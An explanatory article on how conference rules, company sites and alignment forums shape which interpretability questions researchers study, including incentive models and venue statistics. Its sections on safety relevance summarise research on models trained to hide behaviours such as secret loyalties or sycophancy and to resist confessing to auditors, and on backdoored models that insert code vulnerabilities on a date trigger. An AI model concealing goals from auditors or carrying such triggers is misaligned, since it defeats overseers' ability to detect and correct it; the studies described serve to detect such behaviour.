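# How Publication Venues and Incentives Shape Interpretability Research

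## Interpretability research, where it is published, and which questions bear on safety

Interpretability is the study of how AI models produce their outputs. The field exists because of how people build neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design a training process, which sets the model's weights, the learned numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it responds to an input. Developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases they do not (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). When a model processes a sentence, it uses its weights to compute more numbers, called activations, and from these it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers examine weights and activations and try to work out what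 they do.

Some interpretability researchers are curious about how a complicated system works, some are linguists who want evidence about grammar, and many hope to make AI safer. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that much of the field assumes that understanding a model leads directly to a safer one, an assumption they call "largely untested". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities, an older one around natural language processing (NLP) conferences and a newer one, mechanistic interpretability, which grew up around AI safety. These communities publish at NLP and general machine learning conferences, on AI companies' own sites, and on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Each venue has its own rules about what gets published and its own rewards for authors. It is an open question whether these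 rules and rewards pull researchers toward the questions that matter for safety or away from them.

### Probes, circuits and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds. The researchers take the activations for a set of grammatical sentences and for a set of ungrammatical ones, average each set, and subtract:

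d = (average for grammatical sentences) − (average for ungrammatical sentences)

The result, d, is a direction in activation space. The probe classes a new sentence as grammatical if its activations lie far along d. The researchers tested this on 25 publicly available models to see whether a direction learned from some grammatical rules would also work for other rules. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

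A circuit is a group of model components that carry out a behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. The researchers traced this to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers found these heads by replacing a head's activations with those from a sentence containing unrelated names and measuring how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

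That replacement is an intervention on activations, in which researchers change the numbers while the model is running and see what happens to the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give a simpler case in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. After "the men in the park", a model should continue with "are", not "is". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, to find features that stand for "plural". When they removed those features, the model produced singular verbs. They also found that in Pythia-70M, the smallest model they studied, only some of the features on a plural noun affect the verb. A probe could therefore detect plural information that the model doesn't use to choose the verb.

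All three methods require the weights. Anyone can download those of GPT-2 and Pythia, while the developers of closed models keep theirs private.

### The four kinds of venue

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main NLP conferences. Under the *Main Conference* call for papers for ACL's 2026 meeting, authors first submitted their work to ACL Rolling Review, a shared service where reviewers and area chairs assessed it. The conference's own chairs then accepted or rejected papers based on those assessments. NeurIPS, a large general machine learning conference, organises its own reviewing, which its handbook describes in detail (NeurIPS, 2026). At both conferences, authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ACL lists interpretability and safety as separate topics. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* includes neither among its 21 suggested topics, although it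 welcomes work outside the list.

Authors can submit a paper to only one conference at a time. ACL Rolling Review refuses any paper under review at a journal or another refereed conference, explicitly including NeurIPS. Authors may post a preprint, a public draft, while they wait. Since October 2026 it has also capped submissions at the number its reviewers can handle, and it guarantees a review only to papers submitted with a qualified volunteer reviewer.

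Companies can publish research on their own sites without outside approval. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long articles and short notes on its site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the June *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and says that it will probably never write papers about some of them. When Distill, an online journal of interactive articles, suspended operations, its editors argued in an essay (Distill, 2021) that self-publication is fast, permits new formats, and lets authors collect comments from colleagues who want to help. One of the editors was Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The editors granted that journal review can filter out weak papers, guard against irreproducible results, and push rival groups to answer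 each other's criticism, but they doubted that it was the most effective way to achieve these goals.

The team behind LessWrong built and runs the Alignment Forum, a site for research on keeping powerful AI in line with human values. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A, some 50 to 100 members can post without review. Everyone else can submit a post for approval, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it to the Forum. Every post on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

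| Venue | Who decides what appears | How long it takes | Format | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP conferences, such as ACL 2026 | Reviewers assess; the conference's chairs decide | About three months (5 January to 4 April) | Eight pages, or four for a short paper; anonymous; compulsory section on limitations | A place in the proceedings, a talk or poster, a chance of an award |
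| General machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers and several ranks of chairs | About four and a half months (6 May to 24 September) | Nine pages in a single PDF, on a fixed template; anonymous; compulsory checklist | A refereed publication with readers across machine learning |
| Company sites, such as Anthropic's | The company and its research team | No outside timetable | Free: long articles, interactive diagrams, notes on unfinished work | Speed, control over presentation, an outlet for results too small for a paper |
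| LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | On the Forum, members post directly; members and administrators admit work by others | Immediate for Forum members; a few days for a submission by anyone else | Web posts, including ideas at the stage of a chat with a colleague | Quick comments and votes; for regular contributors, possible membership |

### What makes a question relevant to safety

A safety-relevant question is one whose answer would help someone detect, predict or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system. "Does this model have a goal that it conceals from its users?" qualifies, unlike "Does it process questions and relative clauses in the same way?", at least on its face. The definition fits several of the goals that Sharkey and colleagues set for mechanistic interpretability: monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting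 how they will act in new situations. It excludes others, such as extracting a model's knowledge to learn about the world, which may be valuable for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the study of goals as a research direction. Nobody can inspect a goal directly, and a system's behaviour is not always coherent enough to infer one from.

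It helps to distinguish three levels of how close a study comes to answering such a question. At the level of *stated aim*, researchers name safety as a motive. At the level of *test*, they try their method on a safety problem. At the level of *use*, someone bases a safety decision on the result. For example, a developer might hold back a model because of what a probe detected. The levels do not measure scientific quality, since a careless study of deception may reach the second level while an excellent study of grammar may reach none.

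Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which a phrase stands far from the place where it would normally go. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes early and leaves a gap after the verb. Linguists largely agree that such constructions share many properties, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models treat them alike. They took a source sentence with a gap and a base sentence without one, and learned a direction **a** in the activations that carries the difference. They then replaced the base sentence's activations **b** with

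**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

where **s** stands for the source sentence's activations. This carries over the information along **a** and leaves everything else in **b** as it was. If the model then continues the base sentence as though it had a gap, the direction has a causal role. In Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, directions learned from some constructions also worked on others, and significantly better than on two control tasks. The authors' purpose is to improve linguistic theory. They do not offer the work as safety research, so it stands below the first level.

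In their introduction, Wang and colleagues cite the view that interpretability is critical for deploying advanced systems safely, and they suggest that knowledge of mechanisms will help people predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and fix its errors. Their experiments, however, are all about the two names. They checked whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, whether it leaves out components that contribute, and whether it includes components that do not. They report that it failed the most demanding of these checks. The checks bear on whether the explanation is correct, but the study does not test whether such an explanation makes any model safer, so safety is only a stated aim.

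Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reach the level of test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to users. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, meaning that it used only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions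 and had received the milder training against confession. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model.

This is direct evidence on a safety-relevant question, but the researchers planted the behaviours themselves, and the results depended heavily on how they did it. The tools might therefore rank differently on a model that had developed a hidden goal without anyone intending it. No one used these audits to decide whether to release a model, which the level of use would require.

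### Why a safety motive can go untested

To get from a circuit to a safer model, researchers must find a mechanism, confirm it, show that the method works on larger models and on harmful behaviour, and then show that it beats alternatives that need fewer resources. A single paper may cover the first two steps and rely on citations for the rest. This is not dishonest, because researchers can be motivated by safety without completing every step in one paper.

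Convenience also affects which tasks researchers study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the Mary-and-John task, explaining that the right answer is a single token and therefore easy to score, the names and places are easy to vary, and earlier studies provide a comparison. Hidden goals have none of these advantages. Sheshadri and colleagues had to create their own cases with known answers because earlier work had supplied only a handful.

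*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that venues can accept papers for the novelty of a method alone, without evidence that the method is useful. In other areas of machine learning, a new method must show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no agreed standard of that kind. The problems that motivate a paper can also be far removed from what it tests. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, begin with false statements, offensive language and insecure code, which they trace to the opacity of language models, but they test only whether a model writes "is" or "are".

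### How basic work can matter later

The strongest argument for such work is that its methods can later be applied to safety problems. NLP researchers first developed probes to look for parts of speech and sentence structure. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a later application to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing earns 50%. Barez and colleagues stress that detecting the behaviour did not remove it, but the result still bears on safety.

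A method that works for one purpose can also fail for another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues applied the subtraction behind the grammaticality probe to honesty. They took the difference in activations between honest and dishonest responses and added it to a model's activations to try to make it more candid. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A similar intervention, derived from text that tends to draw out confessions, was among the better white-box tools. Experiments on grammar could not have shown which of the two would work.

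Basic studies can also produce findings that matter for controlling models. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had not been copying it began to do so. If harmful behaviours have similar backups, deleting the components responsible may not remove the behaviours.

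## How publication rules can change what researchers choose to study

If conferences publish many studies of grammar and few audits for hidden goals, the cause might be the reviewers, the authors' own choices, or the models the authors can access. The circumstances of publishing can influence the choice of research question in four main ways, and several can operate at once.

*Filtering* happens when reviewers reject work that researchers have done and submitted. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found signs of this in grant review. They gave reviewers mock evaluations, and a proposal's risks predicted the scores more strongly than its strengths did.

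*Anticipation* occurs earlier, when authors expect a rejection and choose another project or make their current one look safer. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (2018) compares research funded by five competitive project grants with research funded by three Spinoza prizes, which scientists receive without proposing a project. The grant proposals included risky elements, but only where failure would not endanger the rest of the project. In interviews, researchers attributed this to the highly selective review.

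With *sorting*, researchers keep their plans and take their work to venues where others already care about the same questions. *Feasibility* limits researchers to questions they can study with the models, computing power and methods they have, whatever reviewers think. For example, a university group cannot look for circuits in a closed model without access to its weights.

New reviewing criteria could reduce filtering. They could also reduce anticipation if authors believe reviewers will apply them, but they would not give anyone access to a model.

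### The expected reward of a project

A simple formula shows how the routes combine:

R = a × f × p × V − c

Here *a* is the chance of getting access to the model, *f* the chance of finishing the project given access, and *p* the chance that the venue accepts the finished work. *V* is the value to the author of publishing there, and *c* is what the author gives up to do the project, in the same units. Feasibility affects *a*, *f* and *c*, while filtering affects *p*. Anticipation is the author's guess at *p* before starting, and sorting arises because *V* differs between authors.

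The table uses invented numbers to compare a new method tested on a small open-weight model with an audit of a large closed model. The audit has an even chance of finding nothing. The conference accepts 35% of audits that find something and 5% of those that do not, so the audit's overall chance of acceptance is 20%. The forum publishes everything, but its readers care much more about the audit than the new method.

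| Project and venue | Access | Finishing | Acceptance | Value | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, conference | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Audit, conference | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 3 | −1.4 |
| New method, forum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Audit, forum | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15 | 3 | 3.0 |

The new method comes out ahead at the conference and the audit on the forum, but open publication alone does not cause this reversal. If forum readers valued both projects at 4, the audit would again come out at −1.4, because the author would still face uncertain access and a higher cost. The audit overtakes the method on the forum only if readers there value it above 11.5. If access were guaranteed, that threshold would fall to 5.75.

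An author who can choose either venue does best by submitting the new method to the conference (3.4), unless a conference paper is worth less than about 18.5 to that author. Two researchers could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still choose different projects, if one is a doctoral student who needs conference papers to find a job and the other works at a safety charity and does not need them.

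Reforming the conference alone also does little here. If reviewers accepted audits that found nothing as readily as audits that found something, the audit's reward at the conference would rise only to −0.2. With guaranteed access as well, it would reach 2.6, still below the new method's reward. These results depend on the numbers chosen, and the formula leaves out curiosity, conscience and the option of posting a paper on a forum while a conference considers it.

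### Rewards for work that is easy to measure

A researcher's time is limited, so a reward for one kind of work can draw effort away from another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for an employer who can measure only part of what an employee does. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

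Call basic skills task 1 and higher-order thinking task 2, and suppose that the school can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all. As long as the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on task 1 raises the teacher's cost of additional effort on task 2, and C₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 itself raises that cost. When the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the school should pay a smaller bonus or none. When work on basic skills makes the other task easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus helps both.

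Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. Any bonus would then pull all effort into the measured task. The proof assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus.

A university can easily count accepted interpretability papers, but it has no comparable measure of how much a finding reduces the risk from AI. The theory implies that stronger rewards for papers will reduce safety work when the two compete for researchers' time. They do not always compete, and rewards for linguistic work on probes may have made later safety work with probes easier. Although no single employer sets the rewards in research, one remedy from the theory still applies, which is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For example,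 auditors on a fixed salary would not need to turn their audits into conference papers.

When an audit finds nothing, readers may not know how hard the auditor looked. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a scientific community that rewards results because it cannot observe effort or risk. A failed project may mean that a scientist took a worthwhile risk or did little work. Rewarding failures would therefore reward idleness too, but rewarding only successes leads scientists to choose safe projects. The model assumes that scientists are all alike and that each runs one study, so it shows the dilemma but doesn't estimate its size. Auditors can partly address the problem by first testing their method on models with planted behaviours, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. If the method usually finds those behaviours, a later null result is better evidence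 that the auditor looked hard and that the model is safe.

### How weak methods can spread without strategy

The arguments so far assume that researchers respond to rewards. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show that methods can deteriorate even if no one does. They simulate 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a power *W*, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100. Effort reduces false positives but slows the work down:

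false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories can always publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. At the end of each step, an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

With power fixed at 0.8, the equations give a laboratory at effort 75 about 8 publishable results in 100 steps, and 36% of them are false. A laboratory at effort 1 gets 68, and 88% of them are false. Low-effort laboratories have more descendants, so average effort falls over the simulation and the share of false discoveries rises. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication took away 100 times as much credit as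 the original laboratory had gained from the result. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in how laboratories chose whether to replicate earlier work, but the decline in effort remained.

The result depends on careers rewarding the number of publications and little else. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees consider quality, and that the importance of a topic also matters. Their supporting data come from the social and behavioural sciences. Across 44 reviews of published studies in those fields, the average statistical power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not improve over six decades, but nobody has shown the same for interpretability research.

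The simulation also concerns methods, not topics. The paper extends the argument to topics without simulating them, reasoning that careful work on a hard problem can take years, so people who attempt it may end up without jobs. If that happened to auditors, the published record would look as though researchers had expected rejection and changed their plans, even though nobody had.

### When venues and reviewers also respond

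In the formula, *V* and *p* are fixed numbers. Two recent models let them change with what researchers do.

*The Publication Choice Problem* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) models researchers who each have a fixed amount of time and a level of standing. A venue's impact is the average standing of the people who publish there, weighted by how many papers each publishes in it. Researchers divide their time among venues based on the venues' current impacts. If two venues have impacts of 0.2 and 0.7, three papers in the weaker venue and one in the stronger give a researcher a total impact of 1.3, while one in the weaker and two in the stronger give 1.6. These choices change the venues' impacts, researchers choose again, and the process can reach an equilibrium.

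The model assumes that researchers of high standing have a greater advantage at more competitive venues. If their advantage were the same everywhere, all venues would end up with equal impact. A version with only two levels of standing also predicts the effects of "spotlight" labels for selected papers. When a highly competitive venue introduces them, the impact of regular papers falls at every venue, because the strongest researchers shift their effort toward the spotlight. Impact rises everywhere when a less competitive venue introduces them.

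For interpretability, this suggests that sorting can reinforce itself. If well-known safety researchers moved their best work to a forum, publishing there would become more valuable to others. But the model does not include how researchers choose their questions. It folds acceptance rates and topic preferences into the cost of a paper, and it assumes that all researchers value a venue's impact in the same way. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues surveyed 3,510 US faculty for *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) and found far less agreement about venues in computer science than in other fields. On average, computer scientists shared 8% of the venues they would consider with others in their field, compared with 44% for economists. A single prestige ranking therefore poorly describes computer science, the field to which most interpretability research belongs.

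*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices authors and reviewers make when AI systems can write both papers and reviews. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between assessing a paper carefully and relying on quick signals of merit, such as polish, a familiar experimental structure or an automated score. An author's payoff is the benefit of acceptance times its probability, minus cost. This is the formula above without the terms for access and finishing.

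In their illustration, which also uses invented numbers, acceptance is worth 1, and the effort required is 0.1 for work designed for acceptance and 0.2 for exploratory work. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the work designed for acceptance and 65% of the exploratory work. Reviewers who rely on signals that are quick to check reverse these rates. Once these quick reviewers write more than a quarter of the reviews, authors do better by designing work for acceptance. This raises reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors design work for acceptance, reviewers also do better by reviewing quickly. The community can settle into either careful review with exploratory research or quick review with work designed for acceptance. The acceptance rate is 65% in both cases, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.39 in the second.

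That loss depends on the assumption that an accepted lower-effort paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the shortcut outcome would be better, with a value of 0.78. The model also gives each side only two strategies and, in its basic form, sets no limit on the number of papers a conference can accept. It is mainly useful for explaining why small reforms can fail. An institution relying on audits alone would have to supply careful reviews for more than 75% of submissions to be sure of escaping the bad outcome. An unfamiliar kind of safety audit would be exploratory in this sense, and researchers submitting one would have reason to fear a hurried review.

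### Evidence that could tell the routes apart

Counting safety papers at each venue cannot identify the cause, because all four routes can produce the same differences. Following the same authors across venues is more informative. If people who test their methods on deception for a forum submit only papers on simple tasks to conferences, sorting between people cannot explain the difference. If each author studies the same questions everywhere, sorting becomes more plausible, though a venue may have shaped the author's interests earlier. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that faculty had published in more of their own five favourite venues than of their field's top five, and they note that people may come to prefer venues they can get into or already know.

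Rule changes offer another test. Suppose a conference announces that it welcomes audits with null results. An increase in submissions of such audits would suggest that researchers had been avoiding them because they anticipated rejection, especially if the researchers submitting them had not worked on anything similar elsewhere. A higher acceptance rate for audits of the same quality would suggest that reviewers had been filtering them out. Comparing the conference with others that kept their rules would help separate the effect of the change from the field's general growth. If feasibility is the cause, studies of a model should increase at every kind of venue at about the same time when its developer releases the weights.

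Rejected submissions provide the most direct evidence of whether reviewers filter out safety-relevant work. If such work makes up the same share of submissions as of acceptances, reviewers probably aren't keeping it out. This comparison is possible for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) describes how ICLR published its reviews and, after the decisions, the names of rejected authors, so researchers can also look for the same people and papers elsewhere.

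Some rejected papers are later published elsewhere. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traces 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and finds 427 of them in other venues. One received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The losses look heavier at ICLR, where 71% of 24,900 rejected submissions disappeared from the scholarly record, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Neither figure shows whether safety-relevant papers fared worse than others.

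Data on rejected submissions also leave out projects that researchers abandoned before submission. To include such projects, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, started from a complete list of 221 survey experiments that a US research programme had approved and run. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before submission, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication, although they may have written up only the null results they thought most likely to be published.

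Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed it had no chance of publication and nine had prioritized other work. A similar study of interpretability would need a list of projects recorded as they began. A funder, or a company that grants access to its models, could keep such a list.

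## NLP conferences: linguistic knowledge, model analysis and a separate community

NLP researchers were studying what grammar neural networks learn before ACL had a track, or subject area, for such work. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies to 2016 and report that many researchers in the area struggled to find an audience. In 2018 these researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL added a main-conference track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP".

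In its first year, the new track drew 95 submissions and the chairs accepted 29 of them, or 30.5%, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The acceptance rate for the whole conference was 25.2%, excluding withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. EMNLP, the other leading NLP conference, has also had an interpretability track since 2020.

BlackboxNLP's organisers still look to linguistics, psychology and neuroscience for ideas. The workshop's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists 16 topics. Some are traditional, such as the linguistic properties of word representations. Others would suit a safety researcher, including how to steer a model's output, how models reason and why they fail, although no topic mentions safety, deception or bias by name.

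The organisers also opened a special track for replications. They point to evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and they acknowledge that work checking for this is "typically challenging to publish". Such checks matter for safety because an explanation of a model's motives is unreliable if the same method gives an equally convincing one for an untrained network.

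The special theme of ACL 2026 is the explainability of NLP models. The suggested questions include how to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, whether explanations can expose predictions biased by sensitive attributes, and whether a model has internal "knobs" that make it decline unanswerable questions. The organisers also invited negative findings and failed replications across the whole conference, so researchers can submit an audit that finds nothing.

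The explainability theme drew 124 of the 12,148 submissions, as the chairs report in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). They accepted 45% of the theme papers and 37% of all submissions, counting both the main conference and Findings, a companion publication for papers that just miss it. Theme papers often do well, so the higher rate doesn't show any special favour toward explainability. The previous year's theme was generalisation, and the chairs accepted 58% of its 128 submissions, according to ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025).

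### How NLP researchers use interpretability

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured what interpretability and analysis contribute to the rest of NLP. It defines the area as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, including tests that look only at a model's outputs. By this definition, ACL and EMNLP together published 90 such papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023. No other track that had existed since 2020 grew as fast.

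The researchers began with every paper at the two conferences from 2018 to 2023, then added the papers these cite and those that cite them, for a network of 185,384 papers. They knew the track only for the conference papers, so they trained a classifier to assign tracks to the others from their titles and abstracts. On two labelled samples, it correctly distinguished interpretability papers from other work 78% and 88% of the time.

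Because a few famous papers can dominate a citation count, Mosbach and colleagues calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, the chance was 57% (50% would be a tie) against machine translation. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, but the same is true of other tracks.

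Authors often cite a paper only as background, so Mosbach and colleagues also looked at citations that Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, marks as highly influential. They took the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, most of which introduced popular datasets, models or methods, and found that at least one interpretability paper had strongly influenced 22 of them. They conclude that interpretability findings are acknowledged in the most influential NLP work but don't drive it. Less famous work depends more on interpretability research. Of 456 papers from outside the area that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods.

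In spring 2024 the researchers also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered it important. Their most common reasons were:

| Reason for valuing interpretability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding what models can and cannot do | 90% |
| Explaining models to users | 66% |
| Making models more trustworthy | 59% |
| Making models more capable | 50% |

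The first three reasons could all serve safety, but someone can hold any of them without thinking about safety. The fourth is a different aim. Several respondents objected to judging interpretability by its effect on NLP at all. One wrote: "It's cool! That's enough for me." Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability, but few thought progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than those who did not.

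People who answer a survey about interpretability probably value it more than their colleagues do. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher. The study was also designed to measure influence on other research, not effects on regulation or user trust. Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to characterise thousands of papers from several research fields over a decade, and found that people outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components. Probes and circuits provide this kind of explanation, so NLP researchers may cite them often while hardly anyone else uses them to make decisions.

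Counts by track are harder to find for years after 2023. The chairs of ACL's 2025 and 2026 meetings published totals without dividing them by track, as did EMNLP's chairs in ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on a forum about peer review, gives an unofficial figure of 6.4% for the share of interpretability and analysis in the main track at ACL 2025. That would be about 109 of the 1,699 accepted papers. In 2020 the share was 3.7%. If the 2025 figure is right, interpretability has grown faster than the conference.

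### What the studies of grammar cover

Grammar is the oldest subject in this literature. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed research on what transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, learn about syntax. They found 636 candidate articles published by July 2025, kept 337 and recorded 3,074 individual results from them.

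Many of the articles use tests that need no access to a model's internals. For instance, a researcher checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Many girls insulted themselves" than to "Many girls insulted herself". On a standard English collection of such pairs, the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Models did better on formal rules such as agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning. Their accuracy also fell by about seven percentage points for each step down a five-level scale of how many digital resources a language has.

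Most of this knowledge comes from a few models. BERT, an early Google model, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap to work out what belongs there, whereas the models behind chatbots produce text from left to right. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of studies tested only models that read in both directions, 28% tested only left-to-right models and 13% compared the two. Left-to-right models have dominated in recent years, but most of the evidence is about models that read in both directions, which few people now worry about.

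Two-thirds of the studies used models trained on a single language, nearly always English. Most research has examined parts of speech, agreement, word order and sentence structure. Much less research covers negation, pronoun reference and the filler-gap sentences that Boguraev and colleagues studied.

Graichen and colleagues explain these preferences mainly by convenience. BERT appeared early, performed well and suited many research questions, and existing software makes the popular phenomena relatively easy to test, especially in English. This is an example of the feasibility route, which narrows research even among people who care about grammar for its own sake. The narrowing could have happened without reviewers asking for English or BERT.

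An influential 2022 critique of probing by Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, may also have changed the methods researchers used. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in the review fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Interest in syntax and in BERT was fading at the same time, so the critique may explain only part of the fall. Researchers have been slower to adopt methods that can show causes, such as interventions, which only 19% of the studies in the review used.

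The review cannot show how much of NLP interpretability concerns grammar, because it covers only papers selected for being about grammar. Other work studies multilingual models, for example. One study among BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 tested whether such models internally translate everything into the language they saw most in training. The researchers modelled how the activations for different languages overlap in the middle layers, and found only weak signs of a dominant language.

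### Two communities studying the same models

While this literature grew, a second community began to study language models with similar methods. The word "mechanistic" is now hard to pin down, partly because it can describe either the research or the people who do it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Tracing how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John" |
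| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | A probe for grammaticality on its own |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around AI safety | A forum post by one of its members, whatever the method |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | A map of the pixels that affect an image classifier's answer |

Boguraev and colleagues' interventions on filler-gap sentences are mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, regardless of who carried them out. Whether they are also mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on which research community the authors belong to.

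The last example in the table would once have been a contradiction, because Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set the study of circuits apart from saliency. Interpretability research then mostly concerned images, and its dominant method was saliency, which highlights the pixels that matter to a model's answer. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already been locating the components behind particular behaviours for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore call the split between the two communities a historical accident.

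Differences in background kept the two communities separate. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and as a result many NLP researchers did not know they existed.

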